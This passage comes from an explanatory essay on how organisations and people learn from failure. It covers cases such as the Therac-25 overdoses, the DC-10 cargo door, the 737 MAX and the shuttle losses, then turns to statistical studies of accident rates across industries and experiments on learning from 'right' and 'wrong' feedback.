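The Comet committee at least recognized that it did not know the cause, whereas the makers of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients, thought they knew why their machine had failed. Eleven hospitals and clinics had one, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a much stronger beam, which hit a metal target before it reached the patient. If the computer turned on the strong beam with the wrong equipment in place, the patient received a concentrated dose. An older model, the Therac-20, had separate hardware to prevent this, but the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software in the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson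 and Turner, 1993) reports that AECL's safety analysis left out programming errors. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL tested the machine repeatedly but could not reproduce the overdose. According to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), AECL's engineers could think of only one cause, a temporary fault in the switches that reported the position of the turntable, which moved the equipment into place. They redesigned the switch circuit, and AECL then told its customers that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

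That claim made the next failure harder to notice. In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn on her hip. The hospital's staff looked for other explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed the machine could be at fault after such an improvement. When they asked AECL, which already knew about the Hamilton accident, it replied that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury, and that apparently no other patient had suffered similar damage.

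In March 1986, a patient in Tyler, Texas, received perhaps 16,500 to 25,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) in less than a second, instead of the intended 180. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that he had received too little. Two AECL engineers spent a day trying to reproduce the message and failed. They suggested an electrical problem, but an outside firm found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Four days later it overdosed another patient, and both men died.

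The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with its operator, who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed, to reproduce the error. Both times she had typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. After much practice, they could reproduce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL could not do so until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. Leveson and Turner trace the fault to two parts of the program that ran at the same time. One could keep the X-ray settings while the other moved the turntable to the electron position, and nothing checked that the settings matched the position.

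The older Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, new students' erratic typing sometimes blew the machine's fuses three times a week, and then it ran normally for months. The protective hardware kept everyone safe, so the blown fuses were only a nuisance to the staff. A physicist at the university connected them to the software only after the Tyler accidents.

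AECL first responded to the Tyler fault with a local patch, having hospitals remove the key that moved the cursor up and tape over the contacts underneath. In January 1987 another patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different software error, which fixing the Tyler fault alone would not have removed. The program checked the position of the turntable only when a counter was not at zero, and the counter returned to zero once in every 256 passes. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the program skipped the check.

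The following month, American and Canadian regulators told hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL eventually added hardware that protected patients from software errors as a class, including errors nobody had found. A Canadian regulator had already asked for extra hardware protection in November 1985, before the first Yakima accident.

No government ever held an official inquiry into the Therac-25 accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so much of AECL's side remains unknown. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Other manufacturers could therefore repeat the mistake even though AECL had corrected it in its own machine.

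### The crew that came back

Some people who survive a failure can describe it, as the Tyler patients could. The Boeing 737 investigators had to wait five years for such witnesses.

In March 1991 a United Airlines 737 approaching Colorado Springs rolled over and dived into a park, killing all 25 on board. Its flight recorder stored only a few measurements, not including the rudder's position. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, reported in 1992 that it could not determine the cause. Both a fault in the controls and a violent gust off the mountains remained possible.

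In July 1992 another United captain found during a routine check on the ground that his rudder pedal jammed. Tests on the valve from his aircraft showed that, in some conditions, it could move the rudder opposite to the pilot's command. Boeing changed the valve to prevent that kind of reversal, and the regulator gave airlines five years to install the new version. But the valve could also reverse in a way nobody had yet recognised. In September 1994 a USAir 737 rolled and crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people.

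In June 1996 an Eastwind Airlines 737 with 53 people on board swung to the right as it approached Richmond, Virginia. The crew regained control and landed. Investigators now had an undamaged aircraft to test and a pilot who could tell them that the rudder pedal had felt stiff. That year they also chilled the USAir rudder unit and pumped hot hydraulic fluid into it, and the valve jammed. A Boeing engineer studying the results realised that if the valve's outer slide stuck, the inner one could travel too far and reverse the rudder.

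The NTSB concluded in 1999 that this was the most likely cause of the Pittsburgh crash, and two years later it revised its finding on Colorado Springs. Boeing had argued that the evidence did not rule out that the pilot had pushed the pedal by mistake. The valve from the wreck showed no clear mark of a jam, and the laboratory test had been harsher than normal flight, so the conclusion rests on how well one explanation fits all three events. In 2002 the regulator ordered a new rudder control system for the whole fleet. The order did not depend on establishing whether this jam had occurred.

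### When people knew and the fix came late

The rudder investigators lacked a cause for years. After the first DC-10 accident, engineers had one within weeks.

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open above Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold, and the cabin floor above it partly collapsed, damaging the control cables that ran through it. The pilots used the engines and their remaining controls to land in Detroit, and all 67 people survived. Investigators had about the best evidence possible, since they could examine the aircraft and interview its crew. A baggage handler had managed to force the door's handle shut although the latches had not fully closed.

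In July the NTSB recommended a lock that could not appear closed when it was open, and vents in the cabin floor so that the floor would not collapse if a door burst open. The regulator could have made changes compulsory, but its head instead agreed informally with the president of Douglas, the division that made the aircraft, that the company would ask airlines to modify their doors.

Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, wrote a memorandum on 27 June, about two weeks after the accident. He predicted that cargo doors would come open again over the next twenty years and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. *Destination Disaster* (1976), by Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page, reports that his superiors agreed with much of the memorandum but kept it inside the company, partly because they worried about who would pay for the changes.

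On 3 March 1974 the rear door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew out soon after take-off from Paris. This time the floor collapsed and disabled the controls, and all 346 people on board died. Investigators had correctly identified the cause after the earlier failure, but the fix had been requested rather than required. The factory's records listed a strengthening plate for the door's linkage as fitted, and inspectors had stamped the entry, but the plate was missing. After the crash, regulators made the door changes compulsory and required large airliners to withstand a sudden hole in the hold.

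Boeing's 737 MAX followed a similar course more than forty years later. On 28 October 2018, a crew from the Indonesian airline Lion Air found that their new MAX kept pushing its nose down. They switched off the electric motor responsible and landed safely, but their entry in the aircraft's log did not mention switching off the motor. The next morning, the same aircraft crashed after taking off from Jakarta with another crew, killing all 189 people on board.

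Boeing soon knew that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that could lower the nose without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Boeing and the FAA sent out instructions for handling the fault, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same reason, killing 157 people.

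The FAA's decision between the two crashes rested partly on the belief that pilots who knew about the fault could handle it. Within days of the second crash, regulators had grounded the MAX around the world, and it remained grounded in the United States for 20 months. The new software compares two sensors and can no longer keep pushing the nose down after a pilot has corrected it. A repair's timing matters as much as its design, and the fix Boeing was preparing in December was not in service when the second crash happened in March.

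### Repaired parts and returning causes

After its next disaster, NASA thoroughly fixed the physical cause. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings in a joint of one booster rocket, so they failed to seal and hot gas escaped. NASA redesigned the joint with an extra metal lip, a third O-ring and heaters. The shuttles made another 110 flights, and no booster joint caused a loss.

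But engineers had seen damaged O-rings since the second shuttle flight in 1981. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how they came to accept the damage. The original design assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, calculated that the rings still had a safety margin, and accepted it. The next case of damage then fell within what they expected. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer argued for a delay because of the cold but could not prove that the joint would fail. In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed NASA's rules, even that night, so removing a few reckless managers would not have solved the problem.

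Seventeen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern with a different part. The shuttle's specifications did not allow debris to hit it, but foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80% of the missions with available pictures. With each safe return, the damage looked more like a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a few months before Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam dented part of a booster, and NASA flew the next shuttle without fixing the problem. When foam hit Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not try to get them.

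Many people at NASA doubted that light foam could break the wing's hard leading edge. Investigators fired a piece of foam weighing less than a kilogram at a panel from a shuttle wing, at roughly the speed of the original strike, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across. The Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had set up a new safety office in 1986, for example, but the office still depended on the programmes it was supposed to question.

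The physical repair after Columbia did not work the first time either. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank and missed the shuttle. NASA treated this near miss as a reason to stop, which it had not done in 2002, and did not fly for another year while it changed the design.

In bridge building, a cause of failure can recur even when no one has neglected a known defect. *Structural Accidents and Their Causes* (1977), by P. G. Sibly and A. C. Walker, is the source of Petroski's thirty-year interval between major bridge failures. Their series begins with the cast-iron Dee Bridge in 1847, followed by the Tay Bridge in 1879, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and a steel box-girder bridge at Milford Haven in 1970. Each time, the early designs of a new type of bridge were cautious and succeeded. Later designers made the type longer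 or lighter, until an effect that early builders could safely ignore became large enough to bring a bridge down.

A design that works at one size can fail at a larger one, even if its shape and material stay the same. If engineers double every dimension of a beam, its weight increases eightfold but its cross-sectional area only fourfold, so the stress from its own weight doubles.

The designers of the Quebec Bridge lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet and did not properly recalculate the weight of the steel. In August 1907 engineers on the site saw that some of the large compression members were bending, but they could not stop the work. They argued about whether the bends were new, and one travelled to New York to consult the chief engineer. He sent word to add no more load, but the message arrived too late, and the collapse killed 75 workers.

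Extending Sibly and Walker's series of bridge collapses by another thirty years gives 2000. In June that year, London's new Millennium footbridge swayed so badly that its owners closed it two days after it opened. Nobody died. Engineers had volunteers walk across in growing numbers and found that people adjusted their steps to a slight sideways motion, which made it larger. They fitted about ninety dampers, and the bridge has been steady since it reopened in 2002. Similar swaying had already been reported on other bridges, but the design codes did not cover it. The bridge fits the thirty-year pattern only loosely, because it swayed but did not collapse. Sibly and Walker's list also leaves out America's Silver Bridge, which fell into the Ohio River in 1967 and killed 46 people after one of its steel links cracked.

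### What helped, and how far the cases can be trusted

Investigators learned most quickly once they could reproduce a failure. Testing the Comet in a water tank overturned a belief that had survived the first crash, and Hager did the same for the Therac-25 by reproducing its fault at the keyboard. Reproducing a fault also lets engineers check a repair before risking more lives. Failing to reproduce one is much weaker evidence, especially when the fault depends on a fast typist or a valve at an unusual temperature. AECL's engineers tried for a day to produce Malfunction 54, and took their failure as a reason to doubt that their machine had hurt anyone. A test can also mislead when it does reproduce the failure. De Havilland's test produced a crack in the right place, but only after far more cycles than the crashed Comets had flown.

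Investigators can usually reproduce a failure only if a witness or enough of the machine survives. Hager had an operator with a good memory, and the rudder investigators had a crew and a whole aircraft. Searchers recovered most of the Elba Comet from the sea, using underwater television to help find it. The DC-10 that landed in Detroit provided better evidence than any of these, but that did not prevent the crash near Paris. Evidence helps investigators find a cause, but someone else still has to pay for the repair and make sure that it reaches every aircraft.

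Grounding a fleet gives people time to find the cause of a failure and fix it before anyone else is hurt. After the Comet crash off Elba, that protection ended when BOAC and the minister let the aircraft return to service without a diagnosis. The 737 kept flying throughout the rudder investigation. The Therac-25 stayed in use for nine months after American regulators had declared it defective, and it injured a sixth patient in that time. Officials hesitate to ground a fleet because it is expensive. De Havilland lost its lead to Boeing while the Comet was out of service. Officials also cannot prove that an early grounding was necessary if it prevents the accident.

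Like Petroski's bridges, these cases cannot show how often a first failure is enough, because people know them for what happened afterwards. Suppose engineers removed the root cause after 90 of 100 first failures. The other ten might lead to second disasters, each the subject of inquiries and books, while most of the 90 were forgotten. A reader of those books would find that people had failed to learn in every case. The opposite error can also occur. When a root cause remains but by luck never produces a second accident, the local patch looks like a success.

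Hindsight also distorts the details. De Havilland saw the 1953 crack among many reassuring test results, but it looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows that the Comet's windows failed. Vaughan made the same objection to earlier accounts of Challenger, in which the O-ring damage stood out far more than it did to the engineers who reviewed it flight by flight. A fair test of whether people miss warnings must also include warnings that looked just as serious but came to nothing.

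## Industry statistics: how much accident rates fall with experience

Researchers who follow a whole industry for years also count forgotten accidents, but they rarely see the repairs. They record how many accidents each organisation has had and check whether accidents then become rarer. If the rate falls because of what people learned, all four steps must have succeeded for at least some failures. Researchers can't tell from a flat rate which step went wrong.

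### What organisations learn from their own accidents

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) followed 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious safety events from 1983 to 1997. The researchers sorted the causes in the official reports into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds. For each airline and year, they compared how varied the causes had been over the previous three years with the number of new events per 100,000 departures. They allowed for the airline's size, age and profits, and for the severity of the events.

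The average was about four events per 100,000 departures. Airlines whose past events had causes one standard deviation more varied (a typical difference between airlines) had about 1.7 fewer. Airlines with one standard deviation more past events had only about 0.2 fewer.

An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety could help. One of his company's pilots took off without de-icing the aircraft. Within a year of that accident, mechanics forgot to replace some covers after checking an engine, and both engines lost their oil in flight. Either event alone could have been blamed on one person's carelessness, but the two together led the airline to notice that pilots and mechanics were both hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

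Haunschild and Sullivan also tested whether airlines that had suffered many errors of one kind later had fewer of that kind, which comes close to testing whether they removed root causes. Across all events, the study found no such decline. It found one only among accidents with a single cause, and experience with those accidents did not reduce later accidents with several causes. The airlines seem to have corrected simple faults, but the study found no sign that a cause became rarer after it had contributed to more complicated accidents.

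The finding about variety is less certain than it looks, because airlines with more events also had more varied ones. The two measures were so closely correlated (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match) that their effects are hard to separate. The largest airlines did not benefit from variety in their own accidents. Their accident rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, but better aircraft or stricter regulators could explain that as easily as lessons from accidents.

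Individuals may learn differently from companies. KC, Staats and Gino (2013) studied 71 heart surgeons who used a new, less invasive technique in more than 6,500 operations over ten years. The surgeons improved more after their own successes than after their own failures, but they learned more from colleagues' failures than from colleagues' successes. The researchers argue that people tend to blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult patient, and so don't look for a mistake. The pattern could also arise because a surgeon's record affects which patients he treats next, and statistical controls for the patients' health can only partly rule this out.

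### How long the lessons last

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined American coal mines. According to his university, BYU, the data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before.

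If the mines had removed the root causes, they should have stayed safer. Madsen guessed that a death reminds miners to follow existing safety procedures more carefully. He also pointed out that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those who worked at a mine during an accident would still be there five years later (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10).

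The 85% figure probably rests on few events. Madsen says a given mine has a fatal accident only about once in 250 years, which is a 0.8% chance in two years. At that rate, the 938 accidents would have been followed by only seven or eight repeats within two years even if nobody had learned anything. Mines that have fatal accidents are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the number would be higher but still small. Some mines may also have had no repeat because they closed after the accident.

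A fatal accident at one mine also lowered the chance of one at any other American mine by about 2.5% to 3%. This much smaller effect would save more lives because it applies across the country, which had about 39 fatal accidents a year. A 2.5% reduction prevents about one of these a year, whereas an 85% reduction at a single average mine prevents less than a hundredth of an accident in two years.

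Organisations that launch rockets seemed to retain lessons better. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai analysed launches into orbit from 1957 to 2004. Of more than 4,600 launches, 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail again. Madsen and Desai estimated that, after one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. If the loss continued at the same yearly rate, about 56% of the lesson from a failure would remain after five years, and almost nothing from a success. A failed launch is hard to hide, and customers expect an explanation before they trust the rocket again. Madsen and Desai found little learning from success but did not rule it out elsewhere, according to the University of Colorado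 Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) described a cycle in the drug industry in which a company concentrates on safety after a serious error, then gradually loses what it learned as managers return their attention to developing new products. Another serious error starts the cycle again. Petroski's bridge designers did something similar over thirty years. One difficulty with the drug study is that a company concentrating on safety may also launch fewer drugs, and so have fewer chances to make a serious error whether or not it has learned.

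### Learning from other people's accidents

An industry learns faster when organisations learn from each other's accidents as well as their own. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. As a railroad's accident rate moved away from the level it aspired to, it learned less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. They suggest that managers near their target make small adjustments to what they already do, while managers far from it look elsewhere for ideas. The result depends on how well the researchers estimated each railroad's target, and a single expensive wreck can cause a jump in accident costs.

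*My Accident or Yours?*, a later study of the same industry by Dahlin and Baum, distinguishes four ways a railroad can learn from failure. The railroad can analyse its own accidents, copy what other railroads did after theirs, or follow recommendations from outside investigators of a particular accident. The fourth way is to obey new rules that regulators base on patterns across the industry, and only this one reaches companies that aren't paying attention.

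Without such a rule, a company may ignore even a specific warning. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Investigators of the 2000 Air France crash found that the airline had not made them. New companies can also fail to learn from older failures. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit, and The Space Review's *All things old are new again* points out that some of the causes resembled those of failures in rockets that first flew decades earlier.

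### A statistical method that finds learning in random data

Most of the statistical studies report that organisations learn from failure, but Edmondson concluded from her fieldwork that few do it well. Bennett and Snyder (2017) propose in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that a common statistical method explains some of this difference.

The method uses an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail. Bennett and Snyder tested it on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of what had happened before. The simulation included no learning, but the method's results still indicated that past failures made new ones less likely.

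Suppose a company's 5th, 12th and 20th launches fail by pure chance. Between the 5th and the 12th, its count of past failures stays at one while its count of past successes rises. The same happens before every failure, so each failure comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that number of past failures. In the calculation, past successes therefore appear to make failure more likely. But launches are not failing more often over time, so the calculation can fit the data only if past failures appear to make failure less likely.

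A second problem makes these false results look convincing. The usual test of statistical significance assumes that the data settle around a stable average, which running totals never do. In the random data, about half of the tests gave a significant result, when only about one in twenty should have.

Bennett and Snyder then examined American liver transplants. The usual method again appeared to show that hospitals learned from patients who died within a day, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data built to resemble the real records. They recommend counting only recent failures, not successes. Across more than 111,000 transplants, a patient's risk was slightly higher when the previous transplant patient at the same hospital had died within a day. They found no clear benefit from a failure in any of the previous ten transplants.

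This test could miss slow learning. Hospitals averaged about nine days between transplants, so ten transplants took about three months. A hospital that needed six months to investigate a death and change its procedures would seem to have learned nothing. The records also identify hospitals but not surgeons, so the test might miss what a surgeon learned from a death if a colleague performed the next operation.

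Bennett and Snyder list the studies of airlines, railroads, rocket launches and heart surgeons as using similar methods, but they don't claim to have refuted these studies, since each differs in its details. The error is probably most likely to affect the launch study, which used both running totals. It is less likely to affect the airline study, which counted events over three years, close to the remedy they recommend. The error would make surgeons' own successes look harmful, so it doesn't easily explain why those successes looked so helpful. The critique won its journal's best paper award in 2026. According to the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the committee thought that until researchers adopt such remedies, case studies are more informative about this question than large samples.

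### Survivors and better equipment

Even a real fall in the accident rate may not mean that anyone has learned, because the rate also falls when dangerous companies close. Imagine 100 airlines, of which half have 2 accidents per 100,000 flights and half have 10, so the average is 6. If 40 of the dangerous airlines go bankrupt, the average falls to 3.3, although no airline has become safer. In the University of Colorado Denver release, Desai cites older airlines' lower accident numbers as evidence that the industry has learned from failure, but older airlines would also have lower numbers if the dangerous ones had closed young.

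Haunschild and Sullivan guarded against this by also comparing each airline only with itself in other years, and their main results held. But this comparison still can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of buying new aircraft, because an airline may have replaced its old ones in the meantime.

Spaceflight shows how much other changes can matter. According to NASA's ASK Magazine (2013), failure rates for robotic spacecraft fell from around 50% to between 5% and 10% after engineers introduced systems engineering, backup parts and tests that simulate conditions in space in the 1950s and 1960s. Early failures may have persuaded them to adopt these methods, but the tests find faults on the ground, including many that have never caused a failure in flight.

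Later progress was slower. *51 Years of Space Launches and Failures* divides launch vehicles into generations. The first had 323 failures in 3,619 launches (8.9%), and the second had 78 in 1,124 (6.9%). Designers of the second generation had better engines and electronics and decades of experience, but their rockets failed only about 22% less often. Each new design probably introduced new faults, as the calculations on reliability growth would predict.

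Most of the industries in these studies also had enough time between failures to investigate each one, and investigators could usually find a cause. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for learning comes largely from such settings. They consider it an open question under what conditions organisations learn from failures that are frequent and have unclear causes, as failures in a new field often do.

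### Why flying became so safe

Commercial aviation is the best example of an industry learning from failure. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will die in an accident or attack. Worldwide, it fell almost 98%, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968 to 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022. The risk roughly halved every ten years. Deaths vary widely from year to year because one crash can kill hundreds of people. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, counted 72 deaths on scheduled flights in 2023 and 296 in 2024.

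US airlines had improved even before jets were common. In figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce, American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in the early 1980s. Alaska Airlines' rate fell from 95.5 to 3.3 over the same period.

Aviation has institutions for each of the four steps. Flight recorders and confidential reports help people notice failures and near misses. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The system was set up after a TWA flight crashed into a hill near Washington in 1974. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew had never heard about it.

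Independent investigators look for the cause. Under an international agreement, they do so to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The American board cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. This keeps it independent of the people who have to pay for them, but it also means that its advice can be ignored, as happened with the DC-10's cargo door.

Regulators can require a repair on every aircraft of a type, or ground the type until the repair is done. They can also require equipment to prevent a whole class of accident. Since the 1970s, for example, airliners have had to carry devices that warn pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. These equipment rules also apply to new aircraft, so they help keep a cause of accidents from returning after the original design is retired.

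Barnett and Reig Torra found that risk also fell in the less safe countries but remained many times higher there than in the safest ones. Airlines around the world fly much the same Boeing and Airbus models, so fixes to aircraft design account for only part of the safety record. The rest depends on training, maintenance, air traffic control and regulators, which countries have to develop for themselves.

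### Downer's explanation, and nuclear power

No test could show that a new airliner is as safe as engineers claim, for the reason Littlewood and Strigini gave. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that engineers instead infer its safety from earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of what pilots and mechanics learned on one model still applies to the next. Airlines also fly so much that rare faults appear, and investigators then examine them. The industry gained this knowledge through decades of crashes.

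On this account, engineers in other fields would need stable designs and an enormous amount of use, as well as aviation's rules, to get the same results. Airlines now make about 40 million flights a year, or about 80 million hours of flying if each flight lasts two hours. The world's roughly 440 nuclear reactors run for less than 4 million hours a year in total, and they differ more from one another than airliners do.

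One objection to Downer's theory is that manufacturers have sometimes made large changes successfully. In 1988 Airbus introduced the A320, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and it went on to have a very good record. But it had three fatal crashes in roughly its first four years, and investigators asked in each case whether the crew had misunderstood the automation. These early crashes are roughly what the theory predicts for a large change. The 737 MAX is harder for the theory to explain. Boeing kept an airframe from the 1960s and added MCAS, partly so that the new model would handle like the old one, which shows that a company can keep a design mostly unchanged and still add a part that nobody has experience with.

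The nuclear power industry was similarly willing to learn at first, but its lessons did not always reach the people who needed them. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators were misled into cutting back the emergency cooling water. The plant recovered because it was running at low power. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and operators made the same mistake. American power companies then set up an institute to share such warnings and inspect one another's plants.

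*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette, 2017) examined nuclear accidents and other events that cost at least $20 million. These became much less frequent per reactor, with a marked drop after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The typical event also cost less after Three Mile Island, but the largest events became far worse. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost about five times as much as all the other events combined.

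In the study's model of events after Three Mile Island, an event that costs twice as much is only about a third less frequent. Costs vary so widely that the average depends almost entirely on the few largest events, so a decades-long fall in the number of accidents reveals little about total harm. The study's data are weak because no public agency keeps a complete list of such events with their costs, and the researchers had to estimate many of the costs. Both critics and defenders of nuclear power can dispute the totals, but it is clear even without the model that a few disasters account for most of the cost.

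### Whether small failures warn of large ones

The best-known source of the idea that small accidents share their causes with large ones is Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the minor injuries at the bottom would reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

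The safety engineer Fred Manuele has pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived. The conclusion also goes further than Heinrich's own claim, which was about accidents of the same kind. A worker who slips on an oily floor may bruise an elbow or fracture his skull, and cleaning up the oil prevents both injuries but does not affect the pressure in a chemical tank.

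In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. BP then appointed a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, which reported in 2007 on all five of the company's American refineries. The panel found that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar injuries, which have different causes from explosions, so they could keep improving while alarms went unrepaired and equipment wore out.

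Small failures can still be warnings of a large one if they belong to the same process. Several overflows of a tower, even without a fire, are better evidence of the risk of an explosion than a thousand cut fingers. Even then, people may not respond. In the coal mines, a minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by only 7% over the following year, and had no effect after that, according to BYU. The figure covers minor accidents of every kind, so we can't tell from it whether miners ignored useful warnings or most minor accidents held no useful information about fatal ones.

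Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2016) could separate these possibilities better because they sorted the near misses of US airlines by how obvious the danger was. Using data from 1990 to 2007, they found that airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses in which the danger was less obvious. The researchers had to judge from written reports what would have seemed dangerous at the time, and some of the less alarming events may have been harmless. But even these airlines, which were among the safest companies in the world and had investigators, regulators and a confidential reporting system to help them, seem to have learned mainly from events that were obviously dangerous.

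## Experiments on people: how well individuals and teams learn from failure

Accident records can show whether an industry became safer, but not what the people involved noticed or thought. In an experiment, researchers decide what each participant sees, so they can distinguish people who lacked a piece of information from people who had it and didn't use it. But the failures in experiments are small and artificial.

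### Learning from "right" and "wrong"

In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach reported five experiments with 1,674 participants. In one, more than 300 American telemarketers took a quiz about customer service. One question asked whether poor service costs American companies about $90 billion or about $60 billion a year. Half the telemarketers then got feedback on questions they had answered correctly, and half on questions they had answered incorrectly. On a later test of the same material, the first group answered 62% of the questions correctly and the second group 48%, about what they would have scored by guessing, according to figures from the researchers' business school, Chicago Booth.

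In another version, people recruited online guessed which of two symbols in an ancient script stood for an animal. The researchers told one group that all their guesses were right and the other that all their guesses were wrong, whatever they had chosen. They then showed the same two symbols and asked which one stood for a non-living object. People told they were right could infer that it was the other symbol, and people told they were wrong could infer that it was the one they had first picked. The group told they were right scored 80% on this second question, and the group told they were wrong scored 59%.

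Each question had only two options, so "wrong" revealed the answer as completely as "right" did, and participants could earn money by answering the test correctly. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach therefore blamed motivation, arguing that failure hurts people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention. Their other experiments supported this. *You Think Failure is Hard?* reports that people told they were wrong later remembered fewer of their own answers than people who received no feedback. People who watched someone else play learned as much from that player's failures as from their successes.

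But feedback can contain the same information and still be harder to use. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, point out that someone who hears "incorrect" must work out that the other option was right and then remember an option they did not choose. Fishbach (2026), in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, accepts that the task poses both a motivational and a cognitive obstacle. The design rules out a difference in information, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of motivation.

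Keith and colleagues repeated the symbol task with 520 people and changed one condition in each of two experiments. In the first, some participants started with $2.00 and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer, while others started with 50 cents and gained 50 cents for each right one. The final payments were the same. In the second, some participants also saw the correct answer after each guess.

| Condition | Correct after success | Correct after failure |
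|---|---|---|
| Money to gain | 88% | 52% |
| Money to lose | 79% | 70% |
| Correct answer not shown | 86% | 62% |
| Correct answer shown | 85% | 75% |

The original effect appeared again under the original conditions, and Gok and Fyfe (2024) also replicated it in *Learning from failure*. The remaining gaps of 9 and 10 points were not statistically significant, but with 130 people in each comparison, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of that size. The evidence that showing the correct answer helped is also weaker than the evidence for the threat of loss. People did not learn more from failure than from success in any of the four conditions.

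### A problem with the scoring

A replication can repeat the original experiment's mistakes. Spiller (2025) argues in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* that the way researchers score the symbol task could produce the whole effect.

Suppose a participant ignores the feedback, and so learns nothing from it, but thinks that one of the two symbols looks like a bird. She picks that symbol when the question asks for a bird, and the other when the question asks for an object. The researchers count her second answer as correct if they had told her that her first was right, and as a mistake if they had told her it was wrong.

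The effect can be large. Suppose people learn half the answers after either kind of feedback and stay consistent with their first guess on 70% of the rest. They will score 85% after success (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) and 65% after failure (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). That 20-point gap is about as large as the one in the original experiment.

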